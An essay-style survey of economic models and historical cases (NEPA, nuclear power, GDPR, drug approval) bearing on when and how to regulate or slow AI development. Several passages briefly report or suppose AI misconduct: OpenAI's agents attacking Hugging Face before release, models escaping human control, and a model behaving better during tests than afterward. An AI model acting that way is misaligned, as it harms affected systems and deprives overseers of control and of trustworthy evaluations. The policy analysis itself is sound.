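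There are two reasons to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly: the damage grows with the technology's power, and most of the benefits come far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them. With these numbers, the faster-growing technology should still begin to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it soon becomes much more useful than the old one. But the most dangerous industries should wait longer before adopting it.

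These long delays depend on people learning very slowly. Under the same assumptions, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. A six-month pause would lower it only to 19.6%. If people learned faster, the delays could be much shorter.

The result also depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, people should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman don't claim to know which case applies to AI, and they say the numbers are hugely uncertain.

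Even so, their argument for regulation doesn't depend on the exact dates. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, although the damage to democracy would be severe. One remedy in the model is to ban the technology only in the industries where it could do the most harm, until it looks safe enough. This would be much narrower than a general pause, but regulators would need to know roughly which uses are most dangerous.

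### Learning from use

Gans changes one assumption in this model and gets a different answer. He assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. He contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harms without releasing the technology.

Whether learning should speed up or slow down adoption depends on whether people can later give the technology up. In Gans's model, an optimist would adopt the technology even if there were nothing more to learn, and a pessimist wouldn't.

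| | People can give the technology up | They can't |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; some pessimists adopt a little |
| People learn in the lab | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

Suppose that a technology can be used for two periods, and that full use brings a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 4 in each. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use in the first period reveals any harm, and people can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to 40%. A pessimist who puts the chance at 30% should therefore adopt the technology fully in the first period to find out whether it is harmful.

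If people can't give the technology up, they should be more careful. At a 20% chance of harm, it is best to begin with about two-thirds of full use instead of all of it, and at 27%, with about 45% instead of none. Above about 29%, it is best not to begin.

Regulators test drugs before sale. Gans points out that such tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, but have trouble finding effects that emerge over time. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave after years of use. An AI tutor might discourage students at first, then help them once schools had adapted.

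Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a compromise in which a developer first releases its system to a limited number of users. A trial with more users is more likely to produce useful evidence, but each additional user helps less than the one before. In one version of their formula, if a trial with a million users were certain to produce useful evidence, a trial with 250,000 users would have a 50% chance of doing so, and one with 10,000 users would have a 10% chance.

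Taxes on harm are less effective if developers are more optimistic than the public and regulators can't observe what a developer really believes. Suppose society thinks a system has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of damage, but its developer thinks the chance is 1%. If the government taxes the developer for whatever damage occurs, the developer expects to pay for only 1 unit, although society expects 10 units of damage. The government could correct for this by making the tax ten times as large, but only if it knew the developer's estimate.

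Guerreiro and his co-authors therefore recommend approval in two stages. A regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator either approves a wider release or makes the developer withdraw the system. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar trials since Britain introduced them in 2015. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 though no regulator required it, which shows that developers will sometimes run limited trials voluntarily. In the paper's model, however, they don't do so often enough.

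The recommendation has changed since the first version of the paper. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and favored combining mandatory testing with liability for the harm a system did. The two versions support different laws, so a legislator relying on this kind of model should check that its assumptions fit the case.

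Both Gans and Guerreiro's group assume that a smaller release does less harm. In the two-period example, suppose the government releases the technology to a tenth of the public and still learns for certain whether it is bad. If the possible loss also falls from 100 to 10, the trial is worth 9.95 at a 5% chance of harm, slightly more than waiting for a perfect answer from the laboratory. But if even a small release can cause the full loss of 100, the trial is worth only 5.45.

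A trial with few users is a good way to learn about biased hiring software or bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of users, but it is poorly suited to learning whether an AI system will escape human control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the model to anyone, so limiting the number of customers would not have helped.

### A speed limit, and the pause letter

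People can learn about AI both by using it and by giving researchers time to study it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides how far to expand a technology that it can't later scale back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more from success than society does, or loses less from failure, so it tends to take too much risk.

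They recommend that the regulator cap how far the company may expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator could raise the cap if the first results were reassuring, or refuse any further increase if they were worrying. The cap could apply to the number of users or to the computing power used in training. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024, so a cap that let it only double each year would have slowed developers considerably.

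Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy. The first is that the adaptive cap gives society the best worst-case outcome a regulator can guarantee without knowing how the company learns or exactly how much risk it likes to take. Other policies might do better with a particular company. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it may have discovered a danger or want to wait for more evidence. Society has more to lose than the company, so any caution that makes sense for the company is at least as good for society.

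This uses the worst case more narrowly than maximin does. The regulator assumes the worst case only for the company's knowledge and preferences, and still weighs the technology's benefits and dangers by their probabilities.

The second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. With a complicated tax, for example, the regulator might find after a few years that a different tax would work better, and a company that expected the change could adjust its behavior to influence the new tax.

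The theorems don't determine how high the cap should be. The regulator sets it by working out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself, so a regulator with a bad estimate of the danger will set a bad cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should decide and how anyone would enforce the decision.

The best-known call to slow AI was much less flexible. It was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The signers asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that laboratories and outside experts could write shared safety rules. The laboratories did not pause, although the signers had also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

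Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, in hindsight, the letter "seems premature". They argue that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. Their point about learning is persuasive, because GPT-4 could not have carried out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so six months of studying it would probably have taught researchers little about preventing one.

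Their point about harm is weaker. They revised the paper on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before that attack began. The break-ins of 2026 mostly did little damage, so their claim may still be true, but it is less reassuring than it was in June. A good result doesn't prove that a risk was worth taking. In the two-period example, a government should wait for a perfect answer if the chance of harm is 15%, even though deploying immediately would turn out well 85% of the time.

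Several good years with earlier models may also be weak evidence about later ones. Kolt and colleagues note that new abilities can appear suddenly as developers make models larger or give them more time to reason. OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test on which earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected that AI would be unable to solve the problems for several years. If dangerous abilities can appear as abruptly as mathematical ones, a regulator should be slower to raise the cap after each safe result.

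Those who signed the letter could also say that they wanted the laboratories to agree on safety rules while there was still time, not merely to wait and see. Whether six months would have been enough depends mostly on how well the laboratories would have used them, which the models of learning don't help us estimate.

### Whether delay costs multiply

Some people who favor early action argue that the harm from delay grows exponentially, while the harm from acting early grows only linearly. This can happen in an epidemic. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every week, 1,600 will be infected after four weeks. Starting a lockdown four weeks sooner adds four weeks of disruption, but the lockdown then begins with 100 people infected instead of 1,600.

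Kolt and colleagues use lockdowns to argue that the case for intervention can weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. A government that closes its borders early may stop a disease it barely understands, but if it waits until it understands the disease, closing them may no longer work. They think this could also happen with AI systems that spread quickly and connect to other important systems.

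Climate policy is a similar case, because carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. Suppose the world can emit only 20 more years' worth of carbon dioxide at the current rate. If countries begin cutting emissions immediately and at a steady pace, they have 40 years to reach zero. If they wait ten years, they use up half of the allowance and have only 20 years to reach zero, so they have to cut twice as fast.

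But even in climate policy, irreversibility doesn't always favor acting early. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in 2000 that the risk of lasting damage from emissions favors acting sooner, but the risk of wasting money favors waiting. A country that replaces its power stations can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared.

The argument for early action is harder to test for AI than for climate change. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and estimate how much warming it will cause, but nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Published models, businesses that depend on AI, and companies with money to spend on elections may make later regulation harder, but there is no good evidence that the difficulty doubles at regular intervals.

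The losses from acting early can compound too. If a rule causes a single one-year delay in a technology, people lose roughly a year of its benefits. But if a rule permanently reduces economic growth from 3% to 2.5% a year, the economy will be almost 14% smaller after 30 years than it would have been. A supporter of early action has to show that the danger grows faster than the losses from the rule, or that the rule won't reduce growth for long.

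### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume a regulator who wants what is best for society and uses the evidence well, but real officials make mistakes. In the two-period example, waiting is slightly better than deploying if the chance of harm is 10%. But if the regulator would wrongly block a good technology more than one time in nine, deploying now is better. Officials may also have a reason to make that mistake, because the public usually blames them more for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product it never saw.

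A government also learns little by waiting if none of its staff can understand the evidence, or if companies won't give them access to it.

Rival countries create another problem, because most of the models assume one government controls the technology. Suppose the government in the two-period example waits, but a rival deploys immediately, and any harm would affect every country. At a 5% chance of harm, waiting is then worth 4.5 instead of 9.5, even if it reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, because the government can't prevent the loss. But if the harm would stay in the country that deployed the technology, the government could learn from the rival's experience without risking harm itself. Each country might then wait for another to go first.

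In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers both the time pressure from a rival and the possibility that people learn too slowly. He imagines a government that promises to limit the risk of permanently losing control of AI to about 1% a month, and to delay development by no more than 12 months, roughly how long a rival would need to catch up if the leading laboratory stopped. At full speed, the laboratory would take 18 months to go from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that can beat the best human experts at almost everything.

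Gan takes most of his numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they describe one scenario and aren't estimates from data. In this scenario, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The laboratory has 30 months, so it can't keep both promises on any schedule unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

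That is a minimum, because the laboratory also needs computing power to develop its models. Gan suggests spending the first months entirely on safety research and then following the original development schedule. In the scenario, the laboratory's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of its computers to follow that schedule instead of half, and it can use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed under Gan's original assumptions. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, including all of the value from the first two.

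Going slowly without doing more safety research could increase the danger. Gan assumes that some of the danger comes from each advance to a more powerful model, and some from each month that a model is in use. Spreading the same advances over a longer period doesn't make them safer, and it adds months in which a dangerous model could cause a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, the passing of time is enough to make people better informed.

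Gan treats the rival only as a deadline and doesn't count the danger from the rival's own systems. His results also depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it is as productive as he assumes, the cheapest version of his plan starts with about seven and a half months of safety research and costs customers 4.1% of the five-year value. Better evidence on this could spare customers most of the loss, but a government that waited to collect it would use up part of the same 12 months.

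## How safety rules can backfire, and what they have cost

In Gan's model, the government keeps to its plan, as do the regulators in most of the other models. Real rules have to pass through legislatures, agencies and courts, where people with other aims can change them or use them. Some safety rules have obstructed what their supporters wanted. Critics of AI bills therefore argue from past cases, which neither side usually examines closely enough.

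### When other interests take over a rule

Tabarrok, whose essay prompted the exchange between Kokotajlo and Ngo, accepts that AI companies are putting the world at risk, but doesn't think this is a reason to give governments more control over them. He expects politicians to neglect the danger, as he thinks they neglect public debt and climate change, because most victims of a global catastrophe would live in other countries and most of the harm would come after the next election. He thinks politicians have stronger reasons to build AI weapons before their rivals do and to protect organized groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions.

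He points to nuclear technology, where governments cracked down on civilian power while racing one another to build bombs. David Mathers, who commented on the essay, replied that government involvement doesn't rise or fall as a whole. A state can spend heavily on military AI whether or not it regulates OpenAI. A law that slowed commercial research would also slow military AI, which draws on the same basic science, even if the law was meant only to protect voice actors' jobs.

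Tabarrok also worries that a successful campaign can produce the wrong laws. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. He thinks AI safety campaigners could hardly hope for more success than the environmental movement had in the 1970s, yet NEPA now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. He writes that oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, and that the paperwork hurts Terraform Industries, a small clean-energy company, much more than it hurts Shell.

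The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that the full environmental reviews that federal agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) examined 355 projects that went through full reviews in those years. Opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects, half of the pipelines and 38% of the wind farms.

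But most solar and wind farms are on private land and never need a full federal review, so these projects were probably unusually contentious. The exemptions are also less lopsided than Tabarrok suggests. The month he published his essay, the Department of Energy removed the size limit on its exemption for solar farms, though the exemption covers only projects the department funds or approves.

NEPA's supporters lost control of it because a review requirement is useful to anyone who wants to delay a project. Congress didn't set firm deadlines for the reviews until 2023. Tabarrok warns that many AI proposals would require permits for models much as NEPA does for construction. A licensing hearing could attract record labels, unions and rival developers. These groups would have less leverage under a disclosure law, since they usually can't block a model by complaining about its published safety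 plan.

A commenter called tlevin thought Tabarrok had identified real obstacles but had shown only that governments regulate badly by default, not that campaigning for a particular rule does harm. To show that, Tabarrok would have to establish that failures like NEPA are more common than successes, or that AI is more like the failures. tlevin's examples of success included the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded gasoline and on CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He added that other people will push for bad AI laws whatever safety campaigners do.

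Another commenter, Mjreard, gave the example of Germany's investment in solar research in the early 2000s. The people who pushed for it didn't have to support restrictions on nuclear power. If they had stayed out of politics, Germany would have had the same bad energy policy without the solar research.

Tabarrok called this fair but said that even specific campaigns spread fear, which others can use to support bad policies. If a campaign raised the chance of a good law by 20 percentage points and the chance of a bad law by 5, it would still be worthwhile unless the bad law did more than four times as much harm as the good law did good. Tabarrok doesn't estimate either increase, and a senator's remark at one hearing is weak evidence that campaigns make bad laws much more likely.

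### Which past cases AI resembles

The successes on tlevin's list are impressive. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would bring about $2 trillion in benefits in 2020 and cost about $65 billion. The agency was judging its own work, but even if it overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still be about three times the cost.

Anyone who counts the successes and failures of laws must first decide which laws to include. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A smoker who runs marathons belongs to one group that tends to die young and another that tends to live long, and an insurer can't tell from the death rates alone which group to use. AI likewise belongs to several groups. It resembles pollution in that companies profit while others bear some of the harm, and nuclear technology in that governments want it for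 their armies.

The rules on lead and CFCs succeeded because regulators could measure both substances, scientists understood the harm they did, and manufacturers had substitutes. NEPA, by contrast, requires agencies to gather information but has no clear standard for how much is enough, so opponents can always ask for more.

By that comparison, the type of rule matters more than whether it concerns AI. A license that depended on a vague safety standard would have NEPA's weakness. A duty to report break-ins would be easier to check. A limit on the risk of extinction would be much harder to enforce than a limit on lead, because nobody can measure the risk.

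### Nuclear power

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses American nuclear power to argue that regulation can stop a frightening technology without a police state or an economic collapse. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. According to the essay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules until new plants became uneconomical. That history might encourage someone who wants to stop advanced AI, but it looks like a disaster to someone who wanted cheap electricity without air pollution.

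The essay gives other examples of technologies that stalled, including geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. These examples show that restrictions can work, but not how often, because the list leaves out the technologies that went ahead. The essay acknowledges that most technologies never face such restrictions.

Critics who say the nuclear rules are no longer justified rely mostly on the industry's safety record. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, while coal causes about 25, mostly through air pollution. When Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, fossil fuels replaced much of their output. The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in an early version of their study that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Strict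 rules may be part of the reason nuclear power is so safe, but a safety agency that looks only at reactors will miss deaths from the coal plants that run in their place.

Regulation's contribution to the rising cost of reactors is harder to measure. Interest rates and construction wages also rose in the 1970s, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff compared nuclear plants with coal plants, whose builders faced many of the same problems. Between 1971 and 1978, the cost of building a unit of nuclear capacity rose by 142% after inflation, compared with 68% for coal, so nuclear plants became about 44% more expensive relative to coal plants. That figure leaves out causes that affected both, such as wages, but it may understate the effect of regulation because coal plants also had to install new pollution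 controls.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the rise in construction costs item by item. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and the paper links about a third of that increase to safety requirements. Falling productivity on building sites was another important cause. But regulation can also reduce productivity, for example when a crew waits for an inspector or tears out finished work because a rule has changed, so the two causes are hard to separate.

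*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. Critics objected that the study left out interest paid during construction, which is large when a project runs late, and that nobody had independently checked the Korean figures. If those figures are roughly right, a country can regulate reactors without making each one more expensive than the last.

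Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the American increase, but no reliable figure exists for its total effect. Changing a rule mid-project is ruinous for a reactor that takes ten years to build, but less so for an AI model that takes months to train. An agency regulating AI could still make the more basic mistake of adding requirements after every incident and never removing any.

### Capture and small firms

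AI companies have given critics a good reason to suspect their motives by asking for antitrust waivers. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Mondaq reports that he warned of "moat digging", meaning the use of regulation to keep newcomers out. By October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* was attributing the phrase to the administration.

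Ferguson also prefers to act after harm has occurred. In a 2025 speech about competition law, he said enforcers should gather evidence of concrete harm and then choose a remedy to fit it, though he admitted this wouldn't catch every problem (FTC, 2025). In August 2026 he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, newcomers have a real chance of competing, which a badly designed law could take away.

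The companies disagree about an antitrust waiver, though. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said he saw no need for one to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind a waiver. Several antitrust experts thought existing law already allowed enough cooperation.

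A waiver that let companies agree to release fewer models might also let them charge more for the ones they had, so the public would have to trust them to cooperate only on safety. Under a law that required each company to publish its test results, the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

A selfish motive doesn't make a proposal bad. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they could sell more of their own. Legislators should judge an AI law by who has to pay for it. Compliance work that costs $1 million a year takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.005% of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion.

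The main frontier AI bills exempt small developers to avoid this. But a threshold based on computing power covers more companies as training runs grow, so the exemption will gradually disappear unless somebody updates it. If a developer's largest run is now a tenth of the threshold and its runs quadruple in size each year, it will reach the threshold in about 20 months.

Economists have learned most about how technology rules affect small firms from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and applies to most organizations that handle Europeans' personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that launches of new apps fell by half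 in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they also estimated that consumers would get about a third less value from apps in the long run. Nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, so when developers release half as many, some that would have become popular never appear.

The study's main weakness is that it had no clear group of unaffected apps for comparison, because most developers offer their apps worldwide. Google also introduced stricter technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which makes it harder to attribute every change that year to GDPR. Many apps have hardly any users, so the number that disappeared is a poor measure of the loss.

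Jia, Jin and Wagman had a better comparison group. In the first version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), they compared investment in European and American technology companies before and after the law took effect. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. This comparison accounts for anything that affected both places equally, but not, for example, a boom only in America. The study covered only about four months after the law took effect, so it couldn't show whether the drop lasted. But American companies with European customers had to comply too, so the comparison may understate the effect.

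*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a broader challenge from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who thinks Europe lags behind America in technology mainly because of its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. These problems plausibly explain the long-standing gap, but Europe had all of them before May 2018, so they don't explain why investment fell then.

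Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) tested more directly whether GDPR helped large companies, by tracking the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained market share. Across all suppliers, both changes had faded by the end of 2018, but GDPR's effect persisted among advertising suppliers.

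None of these studies measures GDPR's privacy benefits, so they can't show whether the law was a mistake. They do show that a broad law can hurt small firms unintentionally. Abiri, who favors AI regulation, concedes this about the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He cites estimates that it raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and that 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. GDPR and Dodd-Frank are better guides to a law covering every business that uses AI than to one covering only a handful of frontier developers.

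### Laws written too early

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI systems mostly by their intended use, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A chatbot like ChatGPT has no single intended use, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

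The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start two years later. Companies expected to rely on detailed technical standards, but the European standards bodies didn't finish them in time. An amendment postponed the duties on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them would have begun. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

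The EU's delay means job applicants and borrowers must wait another sixteen months for the protections it had promised them. Companies that prepared early paid for work they may have to redo, while those that ignored the deadline lost nothing, so some companies will probably take the next deadline less seriously.

Colorado passed an act in 2024 on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, but its original duties never applied to anyone. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They moved its starting date from February to June 2026, then replaced the act in May.

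Supporters of early laws can say that both governments corrected their mistakes before the duties took effect. That is better than enforcing a bad rule, but Colorado spent two years arguing over a law it never used. California's SB 53 avoided most of this trouble by letting developers publish their own safety plans without waiting for a common standard, but a stricter law can't avoid it so easily.

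### Approving models like drugs

Some licensing proposals would have a regulator approve or reject AI models as the FDA does drugs, based on tests the company must run. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation. The regulator's power to refuse approval gives the company a strong reason to do the tests properly.

Drug approval works partly because a drug is an identifiable molecule that is hard to develop and sell in secret. Regulators also know most of what can go wrong. For example, they know to look for liver damage, and they can estimate how common it is from large trials.

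Frontier models are harder to define and to test. After approval, a developer can retrain a model or a customer can connect it to new tools, and it isn't clear which changes should require a new application. The customer may also lack the information to test the result. There are no well-established warning signs for catastrophic risk, and a model may learn to behave better during tests than it does afterward. Carpenter and Ezell compare safety testing to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't allow for a severe enough fall in house prices.

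Approval before release may also come too late, because a model can do harm before it is released. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but someone might steal an unreleased model, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody had stolen them. To prevent such harm, a regulator would have to supervise training and testing too.

It would also need a large staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no AI regulator has anything comparable. Even established regulators struggle to enforce testing requirements. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008.

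Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Federal officials gained the power to remove unsafe drugs from the market in 1906, but they couldn't review new ones before sale until the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could similarly help regulators learn what to test for.

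This gradual approach has a serious weakness if the worst harm comes first. Congress began requiring review of new drugs before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. A country can learn from a disaster of that size, but it might not recover from a much larger one.

### Losing ground to rivals

Even a well-designed rule may do harm if it slows only the country that adopts it. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary of energy, makes this argument against attempts to limit AI development worldwide in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can visit enrichment plants, and satellites and seismometers can detect some of what they miss. But AI developers use chips that anyone can buy, and a finished model can be sent across the world in seconds. He writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers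 looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather.

He therefore expects democracies to obey an international agreement while authoritarian governments cheat. He says regulation that slows only Western developers would be "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution." He also expects voters to tire of restrictions that hold back better cancer diagnosis and weather forecasts, whereas few people felt deprived by limits on nuclear weapons.

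Koonin is right that inspectors can't watch everyone who modifies a published model, but he exaggerates how easily someone could hide frontier development. The largest training runs need huge data centers, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies supplying the computing power could detect these runs. According to AI Impacts, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. These constraints also make it hard to believe CEI's warning that restrictions could let North Korea or terrorists gain ground on American companies. Better algorithms may eventually reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, and then Koonin's objection would be much stronger.

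He supports some domestic regulation. Frontier developers would keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and show them confidentially to a government body that could demand changes. He warns that this could turn into "compliance theater", and that a laboratory, unlike a bank, could move abroad if it disliked its regulator.

Companies sometimes threaten to leave. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might pull out of the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Research is also hard to relocate. During the pandemic, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but AI Impacts says those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. It acknowledges that AI researchers can work remotely more easily than most scientists, so some might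 move in response to a very burdensome law.

Abiri challenges the race argument. He argues that cutting safety rules makes a country more secure only if its lead lasts, the rules were slowing it down significantly, and the benefits of being first outweigh the new dangers.

On the first condition, he cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. But these figures are old, and when all the best models score highly on a test, their scores can hide large differences on harder work.

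A short lead could matter a great deal if AI systems begin to do most AI research, because the leader might then pull further ahead. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year's lead brought a decisive advantage. But if leads disappear within months, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions gain little time, unless rivals depend on copying the leader, because slowing the leader then slows them too.

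His evidence that rules needn't slow developers is uneven. He points out that China regulates AI too. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and Baidu waited about six months to release ERNIE Bot. But these rules cover only products for the public, so a company can continue its research while it waits.

Some of Abiri's other examples don't support his conclusion. Firms that finished Britain's limited trials of financial products received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but regulators had chosen which firms could take part. He also presents a survey as early evidence about AI, but the 57% of institutional investors who said clear rules would help a market grow were talking about digital assets, such as cryptocurrency. He notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. But Carpenter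 and Ezell point out that the main cost of drug approval is the experiments companies must do before the review.

Abiri is more persuasive about security. A careless developer can lose its lead if spies steal its best model, so a rule that makes developers protect their models could help a country stay ahead. Other rules protect the public whichever country is ahead. For example, if a government stopped requiring companies to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, it would make a biological attack easier without improving the country's AI models.

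How much a safety rule affects the AI race depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If a testing requirement holds back each new model for a month but lets work on the next one continue, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. A rule that slows research itself by 10% shrinks the lead by 1.2 months every year, so the lead is gone after five years. People who invoke China against every AI bill are treating rules that only delay releases as if they slowed research.

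If rivals adopt the same rule, nobody has to lose their lead by following it. Koonin considers a comprehensive treaty futile but would try for narrow agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He would model these on the effort to have DNA manufacturers everywhere check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. He also warns that AI may help people design dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

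## How safety powers can erode freedom

Safety rules can harm freedom as well as the economy. To prevent an AI catastrophe, a government needs powers to inspect, forbid and punish, and some people fear those powers more than they fear AI. They argue that governments would restrict people because of a guess, and that enforcement could mean watching almost everyone. They also expect officials to keep the powers after the danger has passed, or to use them for other purposes.

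### Restricting people because of a disputed belief

Narayanan and Kapoor make the moral part of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that governments shouldn't restrict anyone's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." Their example is a limit on open releases of AI models, which would make people and companies that benefit from open models give them up because of a speculative risk. They put the burden of proof entirely on those who want the restriction, so they look closely at reasons forecasts of extinction may be too high and set aside reasons the forecasts may be too low.

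Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate much of existing law. That is right if the principle applies to every law and every disputed belief. For example, reasonable people disagree about whether minimum wages destroy jobs and whether prison deters crime, and governments legislate on both.

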